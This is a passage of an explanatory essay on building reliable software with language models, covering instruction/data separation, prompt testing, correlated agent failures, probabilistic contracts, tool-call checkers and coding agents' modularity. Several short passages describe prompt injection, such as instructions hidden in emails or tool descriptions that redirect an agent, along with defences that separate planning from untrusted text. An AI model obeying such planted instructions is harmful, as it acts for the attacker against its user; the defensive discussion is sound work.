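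Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart. A program that looks up a customer in a database can send the command with a blank for the customer's name and send the name separately, so the database treats the name as data even if it looks like a command. An operating system can mark part of memory as data, and the processor then won't run anything stored there. In *LLMON*, Hind, Ahmed and colleagues at IBM (2026) call this separation a fundamental principle of computing and point out that language models don't follow it.

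Losing this boundary undermines a basic assumption of modular design, that other modules can affect a component only in the ways its interface allows. Anyone whose words reach the model can change what it does, so the ticket program depends on every customer who submits a ticket. If the program sends ten tickets in one request to save money, a sentence in one of them can change the ratings of the other nine. If it sends each ticket separately, a customer can still change the rating of their own ticket, but not the ratings of others.

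Models learn to give some parts of a text more authority than others. Providers mark which words come from the company and which from a user, and train their models to respect the marks. But Hind and colleagues say these marks don't reliably separate instructions from data. They propose a richer set of labels, which would let a programmer tag passages as instructions or data and specify which instruction to carry out on which data. In preliminary tests, the labels improved accuracy by 74 percentage points when used in training and by 29 when used in the software that runs a model. The boundary between instructions and data would be more like the one in a database if the surrounding software enforced it than if the model had only learned to respect it.

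Completely separating data from instructions would also make models less useful. A customer may write "please reply in Spanish" or "close my other ticket, this one replaces it", and the company wants the model to take such requests into account. These requests are both data and instructions, and somebody has to decide which ones a customer may make.

### Prompts and tests as specifications

The ticket program's prompt specifies what the company wants, but its wording also affects how well the model does the task. A programmer can't tell from reading the prompt which words matter. Dingler describes old prompts full of phrases such as "think step by step" or "IMPORTANT!!!" that nobody dares to remove because nobody remembers why they are there.

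Faulty prompts can also be hard to find. In *LIDL*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) collected 146 defects from software that uses language models. In one case, asking an application "what can you do?" set off a web search. This happened because the application had no prompt for describing itself, although the fault appeared to be in the code that chose which assistant should respond. In other cases, the fault was in code that had prepared the request, but the error message pointed to the call to the model.

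DSPy, a framework for building software on language models, separates the prompt's two jobs. The programmer writes a signature, which names the inputs and outputs. For the ticket program, the signature would list a ticket as the input, and a summary and one of three urgency levels as the outputs. DSPy then generates the prompt's wording. Given some example tickets and a way to score the answers, it can try many versions of the prompt and keep the best. If the provider retires the model, the company can run the search again for the new one. BAML similarly lets programmers declare a prompt as a function with typed inputs and outputs, so the rest of the program can call it like any other function.

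Dingler compares this to the split between interface and implementation, and the comparison holds for the types. But the scoring, not the signature, defines "high urgency", and the search doesn't optimize for anything the scoring leaves out. If the scoring counts only correct urgency ratings, DSPy may select a wording that makes the summaries worse.

The example tickets therefore become the real specification. The company might collect 200 old tickets, have its engineers agree on the right ratings, and require the model to match at least 95% of them. This is a much weaker statement than Hoare's, which covered every amount and balance. A model that gets 190 of the 200 right, or 95%, could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 91% to 97% on tickets of this kind. Customers may also start writing about a new product that none of the 200 tickets mention.

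An overall percentage can hide the failures that matter most. If ten of the 200 tickets report a complete outage, a model could miss all ten and still score 95%. Chishti and colleagues recommend setting a separate limit for each kind of risk and blocking any upgrade that fails one of them. The company could demand 100% on outages and accept less on questions about invoices.

Testing also costs money. If every test runs all 200 tickets ten times, the company pays for 2,000 requests to check even a one-word change to the prompt. Dingler thinks many teams test too little because of this cost, since trying out a prompt by hand is almost free. In Kim's data, only 4.5% of programmers' messages about their migrations mentioned any kind of test suite.

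A lack of even basic checks can cause serious problems. Dingler recalls that in May 2025, one unreviewed change to the prompt of the chatbot Grok put political content into thousands of unrelated conversations. Grok's owner, xAI, responded by publishing the prompts and requiring a review of every change, as software teams have long done with code.

### Tools described in ordinary language

Models also call other programs. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives them a common way to do so. It is a narrow waist like the Internet Protocol, with AI applications on one side and tools such as calendars, databases and search engines on the other.

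A tool's entry in the protocol has a name, a schema for its inputs and a description in ordinary language. Anthropic's guide to structured outputs gives the example of `search_flights`, which takes a destination and a date and has the description "Search for available flights to a destination on a specific date". The schema is exact and software can enforce it. But the model works out when to call the tool from the description, which leaves unclear whether "available" includes flights with a change of planes.

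In ordinary software, such a description would be a comment, and a programmer could reword it without affecting any program. For a model, the description is part of the interface, so making it clearer can change which requests lead to a search. Adding a second tool for trains might also change this, even though neither tool's code refers to the other. Tool descriptions also reach the model as text, so an untrustworthy supplier can hide instructions in them.

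### Why flexibility is also a gain

The looseness that makes these interfaces hard to specify also lets a model cope with mismatches that would stop an ordinary program. Suppose the company changes its support form, so that "customer number" becomes "account ID" and the date moves to the end. Code that looked for the old labels would fail until somebody rewrote it. A model would probably handle the new form without noticeable trouble, as it would a ticket in Portuguese or one full of spelling mistakes. Programmers don't have to foresee all these variations or write an adapter for each.

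The Model Context Protocol benefits in the same way. If a flight search begins to require the number of passengers, ordinary programs that call it will break, but a model that reads the new description can supply the number or ask the user for it. A model can bridge many differences in names, formats and units by interpreting them generously, but it couldn't have merged the competing main loops in Garlan and colleagues' project that way.

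*ExtractBench* (2026) tested models on filling in large schemas from documents, and found that enforcing the schema as the model wrote sometimes produced fewer valid answers than asking for the format in the prompt. This is probably because a model writing freely can skip a difficult field and still get the others right, while strict enforcement makes it follow the full structure throughout. Neither approach produced any valid answers with a 369-field schema for company financial reports.

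A model that tolerates changes in its input can hide errors, a risk that RFC 9413 identified in programs that accept faulty messages. A program that stops when a label changes is a nuisance, but somebody finds out and fixes it. If the form starts recording a problem's duration in hours instead of minutes, a model may read "3" as three minutes and rate a serious fault as low, without any error message. A flexible reader is therefore most valuable where mistakes do little harm or somebody will notice them. An engineer who reads the ticket anyway will spot a clumsy summary, but may never see a ticket that the model wrongly put at the bottom of the queue.

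## Can reliable systems be composed from unreliable learned components?

If a model sometimes puts an urgent ticket at the bottom of the queue, the software company could have three models rate every ticket as urgent or not and follow the majority. Suppose that each model is wrong with probability p and that their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when at least two of the three are, which has probability

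3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If p is 10%, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. With five models this falls to 0.9%, and with 21 to about one in 740,000.

The mathematician John von Neumann built a theory on this idea in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952). He treated error as an essential part of how a machine works, as important to its design as the intended logic. In his model, as Gács (1986) describes it, every component has some constant probability of failing, including the components that take the votes. He therefore sent each signal along a bundle of lines and used extra components to keep pulling the bundle back towards its majority value. According to *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018), designers can drive the probability of error to zero with enough redundancy.

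Voting helps only if the components are right more often than not. If three models are each wrong 60% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 65% of the time. The errors must also be independent. If all the models misread the same tickets, adding more such models does not help.

### Programs that failed together

Three copies of one program would all have the same bugs. In N-version programming, several teams write the program separately from the same specification, and the system uses the output that the majority of versions produce.

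In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a version only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases.

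Of the versions, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together in about 126 cases. Instead, this happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight versions failed.

This is partly because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed in every case where the second did.

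Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of describing it inaccurately. The two had studied one small program and concluded only that redundancy may help less than the theory predicts.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent in extremely reliable systems, where the assumption matters most. For example, to be 95% sure that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours without a failure.

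In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of the 48 failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

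Many of the failing programs contained the same error. The specification requires a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. These programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the first circle has a radius of 13 and the second a radius of 5. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

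Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But one bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program. A vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

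*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and it fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

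### Contracts that hold with a probability

Learned components also work in sequence, with one agent handing its results to the next. A contract for such an agent can't sensibly demand perfect behaviour. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, use contracts with hard constraints, which an agent must never break, and soft constraints, which it may break briefly. If the preconditions hold at the start of a session, an agent "(p, δ, k)-satisfies" its contract when both of these statements are true:

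- With probability at least p, the agent meets every hard constraint at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints it meets falls below 1 − δ, the share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Suppose a refund agent has one hard constraint, never to refund more than the customer paid, and five soft constraints on its replies, such as using the customer's language. Let p be 95%, δ be 0.2 and k be 2. Breaking one soft constraint leaves 80% of them satisfied, which the contract allows. Breaking two leaves 60% satisfied, so the agent has two steps to recover. The agent may violate the first statement in 5% of sessions and the second in a different 5%, so the contract guarantees only that 90% of sessions satisfy both.

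If agent A hands its work to agent B, engineers can check that A's promised output meets B's preconditions, as in Hoare's rule of composition. The first version of this framework then multiplied the probabilities. If A and B each succeed 95% of the time and the handoff is sound 99% of the time, the estimated success rate for the whole task is about 89%. Multiplying assumes that once the handoff is sound, B's chance of success doesn't depend on whether A succeeded.

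### Two copies of one model

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this assumption by giving 18,000 retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy, to teams of two agents. Ordinary code scored the answers. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion weights, and handed its work to the second. For each third of the tasks, the second agent ran a different model:

| Second agent's model | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed | Both would fail if independent |
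|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small again | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% |
| A smaller model from the same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% |
| A model from another company, Google's Gemma 3 | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% |

With two copies of Mistral Small, at least one agent failed on 2,418 of the 6,000 tasks, and both failed on 2,177 of these, or 90%.

To see what such an overlap would mean for better agents, suppose that each fails on 10% of tasks. Independence predicts that both fail on 1%. If they actually both fail on a share x, at least one of them fails on 0.2 − x, so an overlap of 90% means

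x = 0.9 × (0.2 − x), or x ≈ 9.5%.

The second agent would then succeed on only about one in twenty of the tasks that the first got wrong. This figure is only illustrative, because the overlap tends to change with the failure rates. When the first agent ran Grok 4.5, which failed on less than 2% of tasks, the overlap with Mistral Small was 29%.

The second agent's inheriting the first one's mistakes may explain some of the shared failures, but it can't explain all of them. In another experiment, three agents worked on the same task without seeing each other's answers, and two copies of Mistral Small still had an overlap of 83–85%.

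In all six comparisons by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the agents' failures were less closely linked when one agent used a different model. Choosing that model from a different company did not consistently weaken the link further. The researchers tested only one alternative model from the same company and one from a different company, and the models also differed in ability, so the results are weak evidence about vendors in general.

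A weaker partner can lower the overlap without being a better backup. The overlap was 74% with the smaller model, compared with 79% with Gemma, because the smaller model often failed on tasks that the first agent completed. But it was the worst backup of the three, succeeding on just 3% of the tasks that the first agent had failed, compared with 8% for a second copy of Mistral Small and 13% for Gemma.

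When a task requires both agents to succeed, it is better for their failures to fall on the same tasks. In the first row of the table, both agents would succeed on 38% of tasks if their failures were independent, but they did so on 60%. Engineers can calculate the correct rate by multiplying the first agent's success rate, 60.6%, by the second agent's rate on the tasks where the first succeeded, 98.6%. If they multiply the two overall rates instead, they will underestimate the reliability of a chain and overestimate that of a backup.

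### Guarantees without independence

Some bounds hold however the failures overlap. If m components succeed with probabilities p₁ to p_m, the probability that all of them succeed is at least

max(0, p₁ + … + p_m − (m − 1))

and at most the smallest of the p's. The lower bound describes the worst case, in which no two components fail on the same task. Four components that each succeed 75% of the time could each fail on a different quarter of the tasks. At least one would then fail every time, and the formula accordingly gives 3 − 3 = 0. Independence would give 32%, and complete overlap 75%.

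The bound is more useful when the components are reliable. Four components that each succeed on 99% of tasks will all succeed on at least 96% of them. But if two agents each fail on 10% of tasks, both may fail on anywhere from none of the tasks to 10% of them, so adding the second as a backup does not by itself guarantee any improvement.

Measuring how often components succeed together narrows the range of possible success rates for the whole system. When Bhardwaj and colleagues gave 717 tasks to four agents that ran the same model, all four succeeded on 53% of them. Using data on single agents and pairs, they could guarantee with 95% confidence only that this rate was at least 25%. Adding data on groups of three raised that lower bound to 41%. Such a guarantee applies only to the same kinds of task, models and arrangement, so a new version of the model requires new measurements.

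Filling the gaps with a standard statistical model would be risky. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed two sets of three components in which the success rates of each component and each pair were the same across both sets. All three components succeeded together 39% of the time in one set but 33% in the other.

### Checking each tool call

Engineers can put ordinary code between an agent and its tools so that they don't have to rely on the agent behaving reliably. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a system called ContrAgent that does this. In one example, a contract allows an agent to issue a refund only after approval and only up to a limit. The example uses assume-guarantee reasoning and assumes that the company's policy service supplies valid authorisations.

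ContrAgent turns each contract into a simple machine with a fixed number of states, such as "not yet approved" and "approved". When the agent requests a refund, the checker checks the tool's name, the amount and the earlier calls, and blocks the request if it would break the contract. The check uses no language model, so the same sequence of calls always gets the same result.

The checker works well for safety properties that are visible in the calls, such as "never refund more than 100 euros" or "never issue more than three refunds in a session". It can't determine whether the customer deserved the refund. Liveness properties are also difficult. If the agent must eventually send a receipt, the checker can't establish a violation until the session ends, and it can't make the agent send the receipt.

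*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) considers a related design, in which the agent submits a proposed proof with each request. It proves that the contract holds from start to close, whatever the agent requests. The theorem rests on four assumptions and on models of the surrounding system, so the guarantee may fail if the real payment system behaves differently from its model.

A checker must also act before the tool runs. As Bhardwaj and colleagues point out, some systems can only withhold a tool's result after the tool has run, which is too late to stop a payment. And a contract on the refund tool does not stop an agent that can reach the payment system another way.

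Contracts between agents can reduce failures even when they guarantee little. In *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) gave each agent in a software team stated inputs and outputs, and let work move to the next stage only after verification. Failures fell by 8% to 70%, depending on the task and model. The tests were small and used a language model to classify the failures, so the finding that failures fell is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

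### A simple fallback

Aviation engineers use runtime assurance when they want the benefits of a complex flight controller that they can't fully verify. That controller normally flies the aircraft while a monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to leave a safe region. If it is, the monitor hands control to a simpler controller that the engineers have verified. Koopman's monitor for unmanned vehicles works in much the same way.

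The monitor has to act early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose that a drone flies towards a forbidden area at speed v, that switching controllers takes time t, and that the fallback can slow the drone at rate a. The monitor must switch no later than

vt + v²/(2a)

from the boundary. At 20 metres per second, with half a second to switch and braking of 4 metres per second squared, this is 10 + 50 = 60 metres. The formula contains nothing about the learned controller, so engineers can retrain or replace it without redoing the calculation.

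The drone will stay out of the forbidden area as long as its position and speed readings are right and its brakes work as well as assumed, including in a strong wind. It isn't guaranteed to deliver its parcel, because the fallback may take over on every flight if the learned controller is bad.

Runtime assurance also needs a safe state to fall back to. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 system that used two separately written programs to control surfaces on the wings. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed the crew to land safely. On a Swedish railway, disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Neither system needed to identify the correct program, but both would miss an error that the two programs shared. A refund agent can stop and wait for a person, but stopping doesn't recall an email it has already sent, and it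 may be the wrong response for an agent defending a network against an attack.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that one monitor can't cover everything, because the information it would need arrives at different times. Their example is a robot that checks on people in three rooms. Before the robot leaves, software can confirm that its plan avoids rest periods. Only current information about the building can show that one room is closed for a medical procedure, and only continuous monitoring can keep the robot's movements safe. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to estimate each layer's reliability from real use.

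### Checking the result

The end-to-end argument suggests another approach, which is to check the final result regardless of what happened on the way. How much this helps depends on the check. Suppose that an agent's answers are right with probability s, and that a check accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − s)f / (s + (1 − s)f).

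If an agent gets 60% of its answers right (s = 60%) and the check is a set of tests that accepts 5% of the wrong ones (f = 5%), about 3% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the check is a second copy of the agent's own model, and it accepts 90% of the wrong answers, 38% of the accepted answers are wrong. A proof checker accepts practically no wrong proofs (f is close to zero), so AI can write proofs about seL4 without anyone having to trust the AI.

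A final check can guarantee only what somebody knows how to check, and it can't undo what the agent did along the way. An agent that produces a perfect report may also have deleted a file or sent a customer's details to a stranger. Preventing that requires controls on individual actions.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

An agent that reads emails or web pages may obey instructions hidden in them. Xiao and colleagues list several defences, including CaMeL, Fides and Progent, that track where data came from or what privileges an agent has.

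One such design splits the work between two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a supplier's invoice and forward it to the accountant. The first model receives only the user's request and writes the plan: find the email, extract the invoice, send it to the accountant. The second model reads the email but can't call any tools. If the email contains the sentence "send this to the following address instead", that sentence may corrupt the second model's output, but it can't add a step to the plan. Ordinary code carries out the plan and can reject an address that came from the email.

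This can guarantee that untrusted text doesn't determine which actions the agent takes, if the code that enforces the separation is correct. It doesn't make the text true, so a dishonest supplier can still put the wrong amount on the invoice. The plan also can't easily accommodate legitimate requests in the data, such as a supplier's note asking for the invoice to go to two people.

### Recording how much is known

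Each of these designs leaves some properties without a firm guarantee, and engineers still need a way to describe them. One proposal is Shaw's credentials, which record how credible each value is and where it came from. Unlike a traditional specification, a credential can be incomplete, change over time and contain several entries for the same property. Her example is a component's response time:

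| Value | Credibility | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 milliseconds | 90% of the time | Requirement |
| A probability distribution | High | Prediction from a model |
| 8 ± 2 milliseconds | High | Benchmark |
| 9 ± 5 milliseconds | Low | Observation |
| Risky interactions | Medium | Human judgment |

The benchmark suggests that the component meets its requirement, but the observations reach 14 milliseconds and someone with experience expects trouble. A single figure would hide this disagreement. The source column also separates what the component has to do from what it has done, and helps engineers find the values to revise when new information arrives.

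Shaw wants engineers to decide for each project which properties matter and how much confidence each one needs. They should require more confidence when a failure would do more harm or when nobody is likely to notice a problem in time to intervene.

Credentials don't yet replace Hoare's rule of composition. Shaw suggests borrowing methods from systematic reviews to combine evidence of varying quality, but good evidence about each component isn't enough to describe the whole system. If good evidence shows that two agents each succeed on 95% of tasks, the share on which both succeed could still be anywhere from 90% to 95%, and the share on which both fail could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. A useful credential for a learned component would therefore also report how often it and its neighbours succeed or fail together, and name the model it runs, so that an engineer can see when an agent and its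 backup run the same model.

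## Do AI coding agents keep software modular, and do they need to?

Language models also write ordinary code, including much of the code around learned components. A coding agent given a request such as "let customers pay in instalments" reads the relevant files, edits them, runs tests and repeats these steps until it judges the work finished. It can respect the existing modules or ignore the boundaries between them, and people disagree about how much that matters.

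On one view, modules exist because people can keep only a small part of a program in mind. A program of 50,000 lines comes to roughly half a million word fragments, which some current models can take in at once. An agent that has read all the code has less need for interface descriptions. If a detail like Johan's control block changes, an agent can also edit every file that relies on it within minutes, so designers gain less from predicting such changes and confining each to one module, as Parnas wanted. Modules can also make a program slower. The fast version of the Xerox group's image software, which merged the loops of many filters, would be very hard for a person to maintain, but perhaps not for an agent. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) leave the question open in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*. Programmers based their idea of clean code on human readers, and nobody knows whether it suits "readers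 with context windows", meaning models that can process only a limited amount of text at once.

The opposing view is that agents have limits too. Many programs don't fit in a context window, and having a model read everything before each change is expensive. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2025) say in *Sharpen the Spec, Cut the Code* that the context limit rules out generating a whole file system in one go, and that very long inputs can make the code worse. Agents that work in parallel need boundaries between their tasks, and boundaries also limit the damage from an agent's mistakes. People still have to check the result, and they can't understand any more at once than they could before. Meng and Jackson (2025) nearly reverse the first argument in *What You See Is What It Does*. They say that people's extraordinary tolerance for complexity has let projects neglect their module boundaries, and that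 language models have exposed the damage.

### Programs that agents build alone or in teams

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) asked agents to build whole programs and scored the programs with hidden tests. They compared a single agent with a team, in which a main agent could hand parts of the work to as many as 20 subagents. On randomly chosen tasks, the teams passed 1 to 5 percentage points more of the tests, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost.

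The researchers compared the code's structure using much longer runs on three hard programs: a tool that shows differences between files, a compressor for web style sheets, and a compiler. The table gives the median of the three at equal cost. A function's complexity is one plus the number of branches in it.

| Who wrote the code | Files | Lines of code | Functions | Average complexity per function | Hidden tests passed |
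|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one agent | 1 | 4,193 | 113 | 25.6 | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, team | 20 | 11,418 | 443 | 16.0 | 77.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, one agent | 21 | 8,341 | 331 | 17.6 | 92.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, team | 26 | 16,130 | 616 | 13.2 | 94.0% |
| Original programmers | 99 | 27,030 | 1,671 | 4.5 | 100% |

The older model's single-file programs passed almost as many tests as the team's code, which was split into 20 files. This is consistent with the view that agents can manage without modules. But the newer model divided its code into 21 files without being told to. Either modules help agents too, or the newer model has learned more of the habits in human code.

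The teams wrote modular code partly because they were told to. In these long runs, the researchers instructed the main agent to split the program into modules and never to let two subagents write the same file. It's also unclear how much the modules helped. The file-difference tool was the only program on which the team clearly did better than a single agent at equal cost with both models. It was also the only program that the single agent kept mostly in one file with both models. But with the older model, the single agent also wrote the style-sheet compressor as one file and did about as well as the team.

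Dividing the code didn't stop mistakes from spreading. Agents often edited code that every input passes through and broke features they weren't working on. In one team's compiler, the main agent added code that rejected any text string followed by a line break, so programs that imported other files stopped working. It then ran 27 checks of its own, all on one-line programs, and none revealed the error. Such edits caused 15 of the 22 breaks that the researchers could explain in team runs, and 15 of 27 in single-agent runs. Two of the 30 long team runs ended with a program that didn't build, compared with none of the 38 single-agent runs.

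The most telling failure came in an extra task, writing an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of these libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent provided it. Of the 76 tests that only the single agent's program passed, 69 depended on this missing connection. As Conway's law would predict, the missing connection matched a gap in the division of work. The main agent might have noticed the gap in its role as system integrator, but it didn't.

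Lyu and colleagues also found that agents can stall while more progress is still possible. After a single agent's progress on the file-difference tool had slowed, they let one copy of GPT-6.1 Sol continue its long conversation and gave the same code to other copies in new conversations. The first copy spent an hour on syntax highlighting, the only unfinished task listed in its notes, and after another six hours it still hadn't passed any more tests. The others passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. Fresh sessions also led during the first hour in all five other comparisons, although the final scores were close.

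### Extending the same program repeatedly

Building a program once is a poor test of modularity, since the main benefit is supposed to come when requirements change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 problems, divided into a total of 196 stages. At each stage an agent had to add features to its own earlier code. One problem starts with a tool for searching Python code, and later stages add other languages and more complicated searches. An agent that scatters Python-specific details around its code at the start will have to rewrite much of it. The instructions described only what the program should do, so the agent had to choose the modules itself.

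The researchers measured how far complexity had piled up in a few functions, which they called erosion. Each function has a mass,

mass = complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 200. If the program's other ten functions each have a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, their masses also add up to 200, so erosion is 50%.

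Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and over the histories of 53% of 473 Python projects by human programmers. It averaged 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the human projects. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 by adding nearly identical branches for each of seven options. No agent solved a whole problem, and the best one, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages.

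Results are much the same for more recent models. On the current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra passes 16.3% of the stages. At the highest effort setting listed for each model, erosion is 0.47 for Claude Fable 5.1, 0.56 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.75 for GPT-6 Sol. It is 0.49 for the older GPT-5.5. At a lower effort setting, GPT-6 Astra's erosion rises to 0.70.

Models can avoid some of this when told to. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 which bad practices to avoid, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average. But the share of stages at which it passed all the tests also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. For most models, such instructions improved the starting code but did not stop the later decline.

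Chapados and colleagues came closest to testing whether the decline harms the agents' work. Whenever an agent changed code, a tool listed the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify them. A control group got the same instructions without the measurements. Complexity feedback reduced erosion in all four models tested and nearly eliminated it on SlopCodeBench, where GPT-6 Luna's erosion fell from about 0.70 to almost zero.

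The agents' programs did not become more correct. With feedback on both complexity and untested lines, the share of hidden tests passed on SlopCodeBench changed by −1.7 points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to +0.1. This is weaker evidence that agents don't need tidy code than it first appears, because much of the tidying was superficial. An agent can bring the 100-line function in the example under the limit by cutting it into four pieces, without changing the program's decisions or their order. For three of the models, when the researchers merged functions that were used only once back into their callers, just 8–18% of the improvement on SlopCodeBench remained. The programs were also small, and no problem had more than eight stages. Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help in programs with millions of lines, but nobody has tested this yet.

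Erosion also measures something narrower than modularity. A program with a few huge functions could still be modular if they sat behind good interfaces, while a program with thousands of short functions that all depend on one another would not be.

### Agents in established projects

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, looked at the links between modules directly. They compared 74 Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of using them, from six months before adoption to six months after. They used a tool to count four kinds of architectural flaw, such as packages that depend on one another in a circle.

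Adoption increased the amount of code by 12.8%, but the number of flaws changed by only 1.1%, which could easily be chance. Flaws per thousand lines fell by 6.7% because there was more code. Projects averaged 333 circular dependencies and fewer than ten of any other kind of flaw, so the total could hide a change in the other kinds. Six months is also a short time for architectural damage to build up.

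An earlier study that Larsen and Moghaddam cite followed 806 projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. Code complexity rose by 41% and warnings from automatic checks by 30%. This is compatible with Larsen and Moghaddam's own result if agents write messier functions but mostly keep the existing arrangement of modules. People had usually chosen that arrangement before agents were used, whereas on SlopCodeBench the agents had to choose it themselves.

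### Rules and reasons

An agent starts each session with no memory of the project. Developers therefore write instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, that the agent loads automatically. These files serve some of the same purposes as the A-7E's module guide, since they record where things are and often which parts may depend on which.

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, compared agent instruction files from 3,346 projects with the code. About 98% of the folder and file locations were right, but the code already broke 33 of 184 dependency rules (18%) on the day they were written. In 26 of these 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file, so agents following the file can't have caused the problem.

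Many of these rules seem to describe the architecture a team wants rather than the one it has. One file prohibited a library in business code that already imported it 107 times. A new colleague who noticed this could ask about it, but an agent gets an instruction and 107 examples that contradict it. Ghimire and Damian suggest stating the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. Teams can also have a program check for broken rules before each release.

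New violations were rare. Of the 1,728 agent-assisted changes to code covered by the rules, five (0.29%) broke a rule, compared with nine (0.16%) of the other 5,752 changes. With so few violations, the difference could be due to chance, and the researchers estimate that a firm answer would need about 54,000 changes.

Agents could instead work out the architecture from the code. Shaw describes several papers from a 2026 software architecture conference in which AI largely recovered the modules and their dependencies, but not the abstractions that had led people to choose them. For instance, an agent could read Parnas's index program and list every call to Line Storage, but the calls wouldn't show that Parnas expected someone to change how the characters were packed.

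A person with only the code would have the same difficulty, but people can ask a colleague, while an agent depends on what somebody wrote down. These written records often leave out the reasons too. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of popular GitHub projects in which 74% of the instructions to agents gave no reason. Shaw considers missing reasons the more serious gap, because anyone judging whether software suits its purpose needs to know the reasons for its structure much more than the structure itself.

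### Generating code from module specifications

Some researchers want people to write each module's specification and leave the code to AI. Liu and colleagues began by studying all 3,157 changes to the Linux file system Ext4 over almost 20 years. Only 5.1% added features, while 82.4% fixed bugs or maintained the code. One feature was a faster way to record changes. Developers added it in nine steps, then needed about 80 more to repair and maintain it.

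Their system, SYSSPEC, generates a file system from a specification of each module. The specification has three parts:

- preconditions, postconditions and invariants, as in Hoare's work
- what the module relies on from others and guarantees in return
- rules for locking data when several programs use it at once.

One language model writes the module's code, first the basic logic and then the locking. Another compares the code with the specification and sends back any errors it finds. To add a feature, a developer changes the specification, and the tools regenerate the affected modules.

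The resulting file system, SpecFS, did as well as a hand-written one on hundreds of tests. Liu and colleagues then added ten features from Ext4 in the same way. One feature, which waits before choosing where to put data on the disk, cut the data written while compiling a small operating system by 99.9%.

SYSSPEC doesn't offer the certainty of seL4, because a language model and tests, rather than a proof checker, check the code. The researchers also based SpecFS on AtomFS, a file system that people had already designed and verified. They showed that AI can write and rebuild modules that somebody else has defined, but not that it can find a good way to divide a system into modules. Their approach gives modularity a somewhat different purpose, because if code is easy to regenerate, the interfaces have to last but the code behind them doesn't.

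### Concepts and synchronizations

Meng and Jackson propose a stricter separation for web applications. They divide an application into concepts, which are independent services that each have one purpose users would recognise, such as commenting, upvoting or checking passwords. No concept may call another or read its data. Rules called synchronizations connect them, each in the form "when these actions happen, where these facts hold, then do this". For example, a rule could be "when someone comments on a post, where the post has a known author, then notify the author". To notify the author's followers as well, a programmer adds another rule without changing the code for commenting.

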